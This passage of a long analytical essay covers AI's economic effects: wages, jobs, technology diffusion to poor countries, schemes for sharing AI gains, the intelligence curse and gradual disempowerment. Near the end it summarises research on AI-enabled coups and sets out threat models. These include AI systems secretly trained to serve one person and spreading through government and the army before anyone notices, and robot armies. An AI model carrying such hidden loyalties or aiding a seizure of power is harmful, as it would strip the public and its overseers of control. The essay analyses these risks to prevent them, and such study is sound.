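Other historians dispute how long the pause lasted, and some doubt there was one. The answer depends heavily on what workers paid for food, rent and clothing, and records of those prices are patchy. Charles Feinstein's estimates show real wages growing very slowly until the mid-nineteenth century. Gregory Clark used different prices and found considerably faster growth. Allen examined Clark's figures and defended the pessimistic view. Even if he is right, machines may not be the only cause of the slow growth, since Britain also had a fast-growing population, a long war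 with France and tariffs that kept bread expensive.

By Allen's figures, wages lagged for sixty years, longer than most working lives were, so many people worked through the industrial revolution and saw little of the benefit. Wages later caught up because the machines needed people to run them. If AI could run the machines too, more investment would produce more machines without requiring more workers, and wages would not have that reason to catch up.

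### Jobs and pay so far

The clearest warning sign in current data concerns young workers. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to compare employment in American occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Employment had fallen among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, while employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. In their August 2026 update, employment among the young workers in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers overall.

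This pattern makes sense if AI does the routine work that firms used to give to beginners, but remote work could produce a similar one. Jobs done at a computer are the most exposed to AI and the easiest to do from home. New graduates are harder to train when they never sit beside an experienced colleague, so firms that went remote might prefer to hire people who already know the job. If remote work were the main cause, the gap should be widest in firms that work remotely, whether or not they use much AI.

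Wu's finding that graduate unemployment has not spiked also counts against a general collapse in work for young people, but it doesn't contradict the 19 per cent gap. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead isn't unemployed, though she probably earns less than she hoped. Unemployment figures also exclude people who give up looking or stay at university.

If AI were already replacing labour on a large scale, the labour share should be falling, and in the United States it has fallen somewhat. Trammell and Patel note that the capital share in the non-farm business sector recently reached 44 per cent, above its historical range, leaving 56 per cent for labour. In the American economy as a whole, the capital share is lower and has changed less. The labour share was also falling for years before chatbots existed, and economists have blamed globalization, weaker unions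 and the growth of a few dominant companies, among other causes. A further fall would be better evidence of the change Restrepo describes if output also grew much faster. Most of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect of AI on productivity.

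## How far the gains would reach poorer countries

Most people don't live in the countries that build AI, and many still lack things that rich countries have had for decades. Becca Rothfeld raises this problem in *In The Singularity Is Nearer, Ray Kurzweil says we'll merge with AI*, her Washington Post review of Kurzweil's 2024 book. She asks why anyone should expect fair distribution even if 3D printers could make enough food for everybody and AI could cure the most stubborn diseases, "given that our already ample supply of food reaches so few" and so many people lack basic health care.

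She overstates her point about food. The UN's food agency estimates that about 8 per cent of people went hungry in 2024, so food does reach most people, though about 2.6 billion couldn't afford a healthy diet. Her point about health care is stronger. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimate that about half the world's population lacks full access to essential health services. Many of the treatments they lack, such as pills for high blood pressure, are old and cheap.

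Rothfeld quotes Kurzweil as saying that "we'll need smart government policies" to share prosperity broadly, and calls this answer insipid. Kurzweil also doesn't say there which governments he means. The American government can tax Californian companies to help Americans, but people in Malawi can't vote in American elections.

### Kurzweil's mobile phones

Kurzweil gave a better reply in *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity*, an exchange of letters with Joseph Ting, an Australian public health academic (Ting and Kurzweil, 2014). He says that the rich buy a new technology first, when it doesn't work very well, and that "By the time a technology is perfected it is almost free". His example is the mobile phone, which only the wealthy could afford fifteen years earlier. He gave much the same answer in a 2024 Guardian interview, quoted in PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll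 'expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045'*. He said that about three quarters of people now have a phone and that "this issue goes away over time".

Kurzweil estimates that information technology prices fall by about 50 per cent a year. At that rate, something that costs $10,000 today would cost less than $10 in ten years. Rich people would buy the early versions, which work badly, and would in effect pay to test them for everyone else.

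Ting replied that the gap in quality remains. The average buyer in sub-Saharan Africa gets a phone much worse than the latest iPhone, and often a slow network with patchy coverage. Kurzweil could fairly answer that a cheap phone today is still far better than the best phone of 1999, and that this improvement matters more to its owner than how the phone compares with the latest iPhone.

Waiting for prices to fall works less well for medicine, because some people die during the wait. Steven Boykey Sidley, in a Daily Maverick column of October 2026, imagines a longevity treatment that costs $500,000 in 2032 and $5,000 ten years later. By then the rich have had an extra decade of healthy life, which nobody can redistribute.

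### Late arrival and shallow use

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The 2008 version of the paper attributes at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries to when they adopted new technologies. It also finds that, during their years of rapid growth, Japan and later the East Asian "tigers" caught up in the range of technologies they used.

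Records rarely show exactly when a technology reached a country, so researchers infer the date from the shape of a curve. In simplified form, the curve is

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *k* ln(*t* − τ − *D*)

where *y* is the logarithm of how much a country uses the technology in year *t*, τ is the year of its invention, and *D* is the adoption lag. The last term rises steeply just after the technology arrives and then flattens, so the bend in the curve indicates how long ago it arrived. The constant *a* moves the whole curve up or down. It mostly reflects how intensively the country uses the technology once it has it.

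Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, estimated both quantities for 25 technologies in 139 countries. These are some of their averages, with intensity of use as a percentage of the level in 17 rich, mostly Western countries:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) | Intensity of use in the average country |
|---|---|---|---|
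| Mechanized spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |
| All 25 technologies | | 42 | 47% |

Kurzweil is right that new technologies now arrive quickly, and the delay before they arrive has shrunk fastest outside the West. But some countries use a technology much less than others after it arrives. Mobile phones reached the average country after 14 years, yet it used them less than half as intensively as the West did. The estimates are meant to allow for the effect of income on demand, so low income alone doesn't explain the gap.

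Comin and Mestieri then put the trends into a model of economic growth. Average income in the Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, so the ratio grew by a factor of about 3.9. In the model, differences in lags and intensity increase the ratio by a factor of 2.95, or about 75 per cent of the actual increase. If intensity hadn't diverged, the ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

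Comin and Mestieri don't establish whether poor countries use technology less because of bad roads, unreliable electricity, taxes, a lack of credit or something else. They find that the gap in intensity is wider for newer technologies overall, but the table shows a smaller gap for the internet than for cars or telephones. The year of invention explains only 11 per cent of the variation in intensity outside the West.

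More recent research gives Kurzweil some support. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extends the data to 31 technologies, including newer mobile networks. They estimate that intensity of use in developing countries is 98 per cent of the rich-country level for 3G and 135 per cent for 4G. They suggest that digital technologies may narrow the old gap between rich and poor countries.

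However, Fink and colleagues' data on these networks count the people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. Coverage can't exceed 100 per cent of the population, so the figure of 135 must come partly from the model's adjustments. They put average intensity at only 43 per cent for mobile phones themselves and 44 per cent for the internet. The mobile operators' association GSMA estimated in 2025 that 3.1 billion people lived within range of mobile internet but didn't use it, about ten times as many as had no coverage.

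Gaps between countries in the use of a technology narrow as it gets older. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' levels of use converge by an average of 4 per cent a year, which would halve a gap in about 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. But countries rank in much the same order from one technology to the next, so the same people are likely to wait longest each time.

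### HIV drugs

The history of HIV treatment is a good test of Kurzweil's reply, because the drugs work equally well in rich and poor countries and cost little to make. American regulators approved the first one, AZT, in 1987. It cost roughly $8,000 to $10,000 a year and soon stopped working as the virus became resistant, which fits his description of a new technology. In 1996 doctors showed that a combination of three drugs could control the virus for years, and American AIDS deaths fell by nearly half the following year.

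The drug combination cost $10,000 to $15,000 a year, and most people with HIV lived in Africa. Worldwide deaths from the disease kept rising until 2004, when about two million people died, eight years after doctors had learned how to treat it.

The price fell from $10,000 to $350 a year in February 2001, when the Indian company Cipla offered a three-drug combination to Médecins Sans Frontières. At Kurzweil's rate of 50 per cent a year, that fall would take almost five years. Cipla's price came in a single announcement and required no new invention. Indian law then allowed patents on ways of making a medicine but not on the medicine itself, so Cipla could legally copy drugs that other companies had developed.

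Campaigners and governments also did much to widen access to cheaper medicines. Thirty-nine drug companies had sued South Africa over a law that would have let it import cheaper medicines, but they dropped the case in April 2001 after protests around the world. That November, the members of the World Trade Organization declared that patent rules should not stop governments from protecting public health.

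Even $350 was far too much for governments that spent less than $20 a person on health each year, so they needed outside money. Donors set up the Global Fund in 2002, and the United States began its own large HIV programme, PEPFAR, in 2003. At the end of 2003, only about 400,000 people in developing countries were receiving treatment. According to UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme, the share of all people with HIV who were on treatment passed half in 2016, twenty years after the combination therapy appeared. By 2024 the share was about 77 per cent, and a year's supply of the standard pill cost poor countries less than $45.

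Chemists combined three HIV drugs in one pill, reduced the side effects and found cheaper ways to make the ingredients, so nurses could treat patients in villages without a specialist. But when treatment reached poorer countries depended mostly on patent law, protest and aid. Politics also delayed treatment in South Africa, where President Thabo Mbeki doubted that HIV causes AIDS. Harvard researchers estimated that his government's delays caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005. In 2025 the American government froze foreign aid, which interrupted treatment at many clinics.

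HIV drugs did become effective and almost free, as Kurzweil would have predicted, but tens of millions of people needed them sooner. Superintelligence might have shortened the fifteen years between the first reported AIDS cases and a treatment that worked. It's much less clear that it would have shortened the twenty years it then took to get the drugs to people in poorer countries.

### Who earns the money from AI

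AI could spread faster than any drug, because most of it arrives over the internet. But a country can use a technology widely while most of the profit goes elsewhere. If a Kenyan firm pays an American company for an AI accountant, part of the money goes to the owners of chips and data centres, few of whom are Kenyan. Sidley's column treats ownership as central for this reason. Ownership matters less if competition keeps prices low, or if firms can download a good model and run it themselves.

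A bigger danger for poor countries may be losing their wage advantage. South Korea, China and Bangladesh all industrialized partly by selling goods made with cheaper labour. Suppose an hour of sewing costs $20 in a rich country and $1 in a poor one, plus $1 for shipping. A robot that does the same work for $1.50 would make it cheaper to sew near the customers. The factory in the poor country could buy the robot too, but low wages would no longer be a reason to build the factory there. Robots still handle soft fabric poorly, so automation is a more immediate threat to call centres and outsourced programming. Those industries employ well over a million people in the Philippines alone.

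In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Alonso and colleagues modelled robots replacing workers in a richer, more productive country and a poorer one. The richer country gains more because its wages are higher, so each robot saves more money. Investors then move capital there, and output in the poorer country falls for a time. In a version of the model where robots replace only unskilled workers, the fall can be permanent.

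Lost tax revenue makes the problem worse. Suppose a foreign company sells an AI service for $10 million a year, and it replaces local office workers who earned $100 million a year and paid 15 per cent of it in tax. The government loses $15 million a year and usually can't tax the foreign company's profits. Local customers may save up to $90 million, and the government can tax some of that when they spend it. But it has to make up the lost revenue just as the former office workers need help.

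The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh, writing in Arab News in October 2026, also expects gaps between countries to widen at first. He thinks they may narrow later, because AI will get cheaper and because extreme inequality will lead the many people left out to press for redistribution. That pressure is more plausible within a country than between countries, because unemployed Bangladeshis, for example, can't vote in American elections.

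If Korinek and Stiglitz are right about scarce resources, some poor countries could do well by owning them. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, has a great deal of cobalt. But it has had valuable minerals for over a century, and most Congolese are still very poor.

### Cheap expert advice

Poor countries may have the most to gain from AI that gives expert advice, because they have so few experts. Sidley thinks a woman in Soweto with a cheap phone could soon get better medical triage than a patient on Harley Street in London got ten years ago. Several studies have tested more modest versions of this idea.

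*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health, which worked with OpenAI. Some clinicians had software that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors judged that these clinicians made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Their patients were not significantly more likely to say they felt better afterwards, though most people who visit such clinics recover anyway.

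*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial in Nigeria. Secondary school pupils used a chatbot with a teacher's guidance in after-school sessions for six weeks. They scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control group on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, enough to move an average pupil to about the 62nd percentile. But the control group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching and computer practice.

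Otis and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave a random group of small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on WhatsApp. The adviser had no average effect on business performance. Businesses that had been doing well did about 15 per cent better with it, while those that had been struggling did about 8 per cent worse, possibly because their owners asked about harder problems. A more capable AI might give struggling owners better advice, but it couldn't lend them money or bring them customers.

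The same limit applies in medicine. A chatbot can recognize appendicitis and tell the patient to go to hospital, but the patient still needs a hospital within reach that has a surgeon and electricity. Sidley says an AI that discovers a cancer drug "cannot make the drug appear in a clinic in Soweto".

### AI use so far and official forecasts

Generative AI has had almost no adoption lag. Fink and colleagues report that the United States' share of worldwide traffic fell from more than 70 per cent at launch to about 25 per cent a month later, and eventually to about 20 per cent. By mid-2023, ChatGPT had around 500 million monthly users.

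Use of generative AI is still very uneven. Microsoft estimated that 24.7 per cent of working-age people in the "Global North" used it in the second half of 2025, against 14.1 per cent in the "Global South", up from 22.9 and 13.1 per cent in the first half. Microsoft presents this as a growing divide because the gap widened from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points, but the ratio between the two rates stayed at about 1.75. Someone who asks one question counts the same in these figures as someone who works with AI all day.

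Anthropic's data give more detail on depth of use, though only for its own model, Claude. The company reported in September 2025 that a country with 1 per cent higher income per person tended to use Claude about 0.7 per cent more per working-age person. At that rate, a country ten times as rich would use it about five times as much. This looks much like the pattern for older technologies in Comin and Mestieri's data, with very fast arrival and much shallower use in poor countries.

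International organizations mostly expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries. *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), an IMF working paper by Cerutti and colleagues, estimates that the boost to growth in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries. Its model of the world economy accounts for how much of each country's work AI could affect, how prepared the country is, and whether it has access to the technology. Better preparation and access would help poor countries, but probably wouldn't close the gap. In January 2026 Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, repeated its estimate that AI will affect about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 per cent worldwide. The IMF's figure for low-income countries is 26 per cent, so a smaller share of their jobs is at risk, but there is also a smaller share that AI could make more productive.

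The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) warns in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), which focuses on Asia and the Pacific, that AI could reverse decades of catching up by poorer countries. But it also estimates that AI could add about two percentage points to the region's annual growth. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* found that the gap between the countries with the highest and lowest human development had already widened for four years in a row. In that report's survey, about two thirds of people in less developed countries expected to use AI for education, health or work within a year.

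These forecasts are about AI that helps or replaces some workers, so they may be a poor guide to superintelligence. They also don't imply that poor countries would be worse off than they are now. Suppose AI raises incomes by 10 per cent where people live on $50,000 a year and by 4.5 per cent, or $45, where they live on $1,000. The income ratio rises from 50 to nearly 53. If wellbeing follows the logarithm of income, the richer person gains about twice as much wellbeing as the poorer one. Under the more sharply curved formula, *u* = 1 − 1/*c*, the poorer person gains more than twenty times as much as the richer one.

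## Whether those with power would share the gains

If AI made the economy many times larger, a small share of output would be enough to keep everyone comfortable. Suppose output per head grows *g*-fold, and a government takes a share *t* of all output and pays it out equally. Each person then receives *tg* times today's average income. If output per head grows tenfold, a share of 5 per cent gives everyone half of today's average income (0.05 × 10 = 0.5). If it grows a hundredfold, half of 1 per cent is enough. If it grows only 2.7-fold, as it might over a century of ordinary technological progress, the share would have to be about 18.5 per cent. That is a lot, but governments in rich countries already collect about a third of output in tax.

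The sum assumes that a government can tax the output. About half of tax revenue in rich countries comes from income tax and social security contributions, mostly on wages, which would disappear if machines did the work. That half amounts to about 17 per cent of today's output, so replacing it would take only 1.7 per cent of an output ten times as large. But governments would have to collect the money from companies instead of workers, and multinational companies are good at booking their profits wherever taxes are lowest. Data centres and robot factories may be easier to tax than patents, because they are harder to move.

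The sum also depends on a government choosing to levy the tax, and it does not specify who counts as "everyone". Half of today's average output per person is about $45,000 a year in the United States but about $7,000 worldwide. If the American government taxed AI and paid the money to Americans, people in Malawi would get nothing.

### Proposals for sharing

A basic income is a regular payment to every citizen or resident, whether or not they work or need the money. Taxpayers fund it, and the well-off pay in more than they get back. Critics usually start with the cost. Giving everyone in the United States $1,000 a month would cost about $4 trillion a year, or some 13 per cent of the country's output, though this would fall to 1.3 per cent if output were ten times as large. Critics also object that people would work less. The Americans who received $1,000 a month in OpenResearch's trial did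 cut their hours slightly, but that would hardly matter if machines could do the work. A more important objection in such a world would be the one in *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), that a state that taxed its AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind the states it competes with.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, has said since 2023 that AI will bring a "universal high income" instead. He expects robots to make goods and services so plentiful that people can have almost anything they want and work only if they choose to. He has said much more about this outcome than about who would pay for it or who would qualify. Falling prices alone wouldn't help people with no income. If the high income is a government payment, it is a larger basic income, and the tax to fund it would fall on the owners of robots, including Musk if Tesla's humanoid robots sell well.

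In April 2026, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a public wealth fund whose returns would go to citizens. The Decoder reports that the fund would hold long-term investments in AI companies and the wider economy, and that every citizen would have a stake. OpenAI leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out who would fund it. The paper also calls for higher taxes on large capital gains, on lasting profits from AI and on automated labour. It includes safety nets that switch on automatically and a four-day week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). OpenAI's web page for the paper describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

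Futurism objects that the fund would tie people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry, when they need health care, food and housing whatever the stock market does. A fund that spends cautiously can partly solve this problem. Norway normally spends only about 3 per cent of its oil fund each year, so a bad year on the markets doesn't wreck its budget.

The size of the fund is a bigger problem. In *OpenAI Proposes Public Wealth Fund to Share AI Profits with Americans*, an article on an investment news site, Miller (2026) reports talks with the Trump administration about OpenAI donating between 1 and 5 per cent of its equity. If the company were worth $1 trillion, 5 per cent would be $50 billion, or about $150 for each American. At a return of 4 per cent, that would pay $6 a year. OraCore's *OpenAI's public wealth fund pitch could reshape AI gains* mentions a much larger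 proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders, a 50 per cent stock tax. At the same return, half of a trillion-dollar company would pay each American only about $60 a year. To replace wages, a fund would have to own a large part of the whole economy, or the companies it owned shares in would have to become hundreds of times more valuable. A government that lived on AI dividends would also have a reason to be lenient with AI companies.

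The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors proposed in 2020, relies on companies instead of governments. An AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they passed a level that no company has reached, such as 1 per cent of the world's output. If the clause took half of the profits above that level, a company that made $3 trillion in profit a year in a world economy of $100 trillion would give away $1 trillion a year, or about $125 for each person on Earth. The money is meant to benefit humanity as a whole, so people in Malawi could receive some of it.

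Signing costs a company almost nothing today, because it will probably never earn so much. But by the time the clause applied, the company might be richer than most governments and have the best AI lawyers in the world. John Bridge argued on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 that courts might have no effective remedy against a company that refused to pay. A company could also keep its reported profits low by spending its revenue on more data centres.

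OpenAI's history suggests that such promises are fragile. It used to cap its early investors' earnings at 100 times their stake, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. Scott Alexander, in the Astral Codex Ten post on wealth after the singularity, thought this was about as socially responsible as an AI company could be, and criticized OpenAI's plan to abandon it. OpenAI finished removing the cap in October 2025, after only about six years and before there was any windfall to share. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares, so the public may still benefit a good deal.

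In the Open Global Investment model, which Bostrom set out in 2025, private companies would develop AGI under rules set by their home country's government, and anyone in the world could buy shares. Bostrom thinks this is more realistic than a joint international project and more inclusive than a secret national one. But it would share the gains in proportion to what people can invest. Someone who invested $100 million would get a million times as much as someone who invested $100, and people with no savings would get nothing unless their government invested for them. Foreign shareholders would also have to trust the home government not to seize their shares once these became very valuable.

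As of October 2026, no large country seems to have enacted any of these proposals as a way of sharing the gains from AI. The closest existing schemes were set up for other reasons. Under a 2025 law, the American government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born between 2025 and 2028. In late 2025, the Marshall Islands began paying its resident citizens about $200 a quarter from a trust fund.

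Even a popular dividend with decades of history can depend on continued political support. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. The state's constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help balance the budget, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that politicians could decide each year how much to pay.

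### Why the motive to share might weaken

Drago and Laine think that powerful organizations look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, as taxpayers and employees, and they can threaten whoever is in charge, by voting or by revolting. Governments build schools partly because educated people earn more and pay more tax. Technology companies have offered free meals and laundry because good programmers were hard to find. If AI did the work, neither the schools nor the laundry would bring in any money. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that economists see in many countries that live on oil or minerals. (Laine also wrote the essay about frozen wealth ranks, under the name L Rudolf L.)

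The curse would affect even the jobs that people want humans to do. Parents may always prefer a human teacher, but a government that gains nothing from educated citizens has less reason to pay for schools.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in 2022. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75 per cent. If taxes on AI companies pushed other rich countries towards the shares that Norway and Saudi Arabia get from oil, their governments would depend less on everybody else for revenue.

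Pensions count against a purely financial version of the argument. Rich countries spend a large part of their budgets on retired people, most of whom no longer work and couldn't fight in a war. Pensioners get the money largely because they vote, and because working people expect to be old one day. So ordinary people might keep their share of the gains after they stopped being useful, as long as their votes still counted. It is much harder to say whether votes would still count if voters had no other leverage, since no democracy has been in that position.

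### What oil states show

Oil states are the closest thing to a test of whether those with power would share the gains. Drago and Laine's main example comes from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each had a single autocrat for decades afterwards, and both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the rate fell only from 263 to 109, and most people are still very poor.

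Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who faced a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did, bought support with public services out of fear, while rulers who felt safe kept the money. Drago and Laine don't find this reassuring, because they expect AI surveillance to spot nearly every serious threat to a ruler and cheap drones to defeat an armed uprising. A ruler who had once bought people off could then go back to repressing them.

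Norway shared its oil money without the threat of a revolt. Listhaug (2005), in *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway*, describes how the state kept the oil under political control by taking a large part in production and taxing it heavily. The country's oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian. But Norway was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic avoided the damage. Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary for breaking the intelligence curse, and note that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row.

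Other research suggests that the resource curse may not be universal. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* suggests that the curse's political effects may exist only at certain times, such as after the oil price rises of the 1970s, or only in certain places. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic, and oil revenue arguably sustained democracy in Venezuela for decades. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over very long periods and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to promote dictatorship. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the effect appears after the 1970s, when many governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies.

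This evidence better fits the idea that easy money helps whoever already runs a country stay in power than the idea that it turns democracies into dictatorships. That is fairly good news for Americans and Europeans but bad news for people living under autocrats. Citizenship also matters, since Qatar is generous to its citizens but they make up only about a tenth of its residents.

However, every oil state has still needed people. Norway gets about 70 per cent of its revenue from other sources, and it needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and its army. If AI replaced the soldiers and officials as well as the taxpayers, Norway's record would be a much weaker guide to whether those with power would share the gains.

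### Institutions that no longer need people

In the intelligence curse, powerful people stop caring about everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the powerful could lose their influence too. It says people keep institutions working in their interest deliberately, by voting, striking and boycotting companies, and also without trying, because economies and states can't function without human work. American workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, so firms mostly produce what people want to buy. If wages disappeared, people would lose much of that influence. Even cruel regimes needed people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, but a state that ran on AI wouldn't have that limit.

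This can happen without anyone planning it, because each step can look sensible to the people taking it. A firm that lets AI make its decisions grows faster than one that waits for human approval, so the cautious firm loses business or copies its rival. The winners spend some of their profits on lobbying for rules that suit them, which helps them grow further.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome from a worse one. In "relative disempowerment", people still live well, perhaps on a basic income, but have little say in what the economy does. In "absolute disempowerment", AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues regard even the milder outcome as an enormous loss of human potential. People's lives could still be much better under it than they are now, but people with so little say couldn't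 do much to stop it from turning into the worse outcome.

They add that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks they make the process look too smooth (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026). In their account, every feedback makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to notice what is happening and fight over it. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. People also act on what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Jedlička therefore thinks that the expectation of superintelligence could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

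Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would resist. They reply that companies would use their growing wealth to shape politics and public opinion, so the means of resisting would weaken as the need for it grew. Resistance could work early on and fail later. A general strike next year would stop the economy and force governments to listen, but a strike would achieve very little once nobody needed the strikers' work.

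### How a small group could seize power

Ordinary people could also lose their share suddenly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought examine how a small group could use AI to take over a country. Today, anyone who attempts a coup needs the help of many people, who may refuse. When Communist hardliners tried to take control of the Soviet Union in August 1991, they failed partly because troops wouldn't attack the Russian parliament. Military robots used in place of soldiers would disobey such an order only if someone had designed them to.

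Davidson and his co-authors describe three main dangers. A head of state or a company boss could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone could secretly train AI systems to serve him, and these systems might then spread through the government and the army before anyone noticed. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. In all three cases, the AI obeys the person or group seeking power.

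*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes a more extreme version, in which a leading AI company builds an automated army from scratch. Its argument also implies that a small lead could become decisive. If economic output grows as e^(*t*²), which is faster than exponential, a country one year ahead of another has an economy e^(2*t* + 1) times as large, or about 20 times after one year and nearly 150 times after two. Real economies may never grow like this, but the calculation shows why a country might not worry about a rival's lead until it was too late to catch up.

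Drago and Laine use ancient weapons to show how military technology can affect who holds power and wealth. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could dominate the battlefield. When people learned to work iron, whole armies could carry good weapons, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. Robot armies would have an effect closer to that of bronze, because whoever owned the factories would not need human soldiers.

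These arguments are about what AI could make possible, and there is no past case to check them against. The precautions would take fairly little effort, though. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build AI that refuses to help with a coup whoever asks, let outsiders search it for hidden loyalties, and give several branches of government access to the best systems. Alexander suggests asking AI companies to have their systems obey the government when the government and the company conflict. That would help against a company that tried to seize power, but it would also help a president who wanted to stay in office illegally. A system that obeyed the law rather than any office-holder would be safer, if anyone could build one that judged difficult legal questions well.

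### Why the powerful might share anyway

Voters in rich democracies could add a right to a share of AI income to their constitutions while they still have the leverage to do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some agreements to share power are feasible only before an intelligence explosion. One reason is that nobody yet knows who will win, so even the likely winners have some reason to insure themselves against losing. Constitutional rights depend on whoever enforces them, but robots that refused unlawful orders might protect a constitution more reliably than frightened conscripts do.

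Generosity would also cost the rich very little. Someone whose fortune had grown a hundredfold might hardly notice a tax of a few per cent, so the voters Alexander is counting on might meet little resistance. Drago and Laine answer that neither greed nor competition between countries has a natural limit, and that international tensions have risen even though the world has never been richer.

Present behaviour is evidence for both sides. Giving each of the 811 million people in extreme poverty a full $3 a day would cost less than 1 per cent of world output, but rich countries don't do it. Yet the same countries spend about a fifth of their output on pensions, health care and other benefits, mostly for their own citizens. People evidently share far more with those who can vote in the same elections than with anyone else. The low cost of sharing therefore gives more reason to hope that gains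 would be shared within democracies than between countries.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that very large gains favour cooperation over fighting for a bigger share. Suppose two equal powers can share the world's output peacefully or fight for all of it. The winner doubles its share, and the loser ends up with half of what it has today. Suppose also that each consumes one unit today and values consumption by its logarithm. Without growth, sharing is worth ln 1 = 0, winning ln 2 and losing −ln 2, so fighting is the better choice for a side with more than a 50 per cent chance of winning. Now suppose AI will make output a hundred times as large. Sharing is then worth ln 100, winning ln 200 and losing still −ln 2, so fighting is the better choice only if the chance of winning is above 88 per cent. With the more sharply curved formula, 1 − 1/*c*, the chance has to be above 99.7 per cent.

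This is a good argument for leaders who want their people to live well. It fails for leaders who mainly want to be ahead, because only one of them can be first, even if output grows a hundredfold. It can also fail when leaders are afraid. A country that expected its rival's lead to become overwhelming might attack while it still had a chance, even if both sides would have preferred to share. Each side would need a way to check that the other was keeping its promises, before the gap between them became too wide.

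### Who should have superintelligence

Payments leave people dependent on whoever makes them. In *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal op-ed, Mark Zuckerberg proposes sharing the technology itself. Meta, which he runs, wants to offer "personal superintelligence" to billions of people. He asks whether superintelligence will belong to a few institutions or be "a tool that empowers everyone" (quoted in Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026).

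Infobae gives a fuller account of his reasoning. If only a handful of institutions had superintelligence, he writes, they would end up controlling the economy, science and politics, even if they meant well. He argues that no single system could be benevolent to everyone, because people disagree about what a good life is. He gives the example of a lawsuit in which only one side has a superintelligent lawyer, which would give that side an unfair advantage even if it was in the wrong. If both sides had one, he argues, the courts would be fairer and faster than they are now. He also expects wide access to create jobs, because people could start businesses without much capital.

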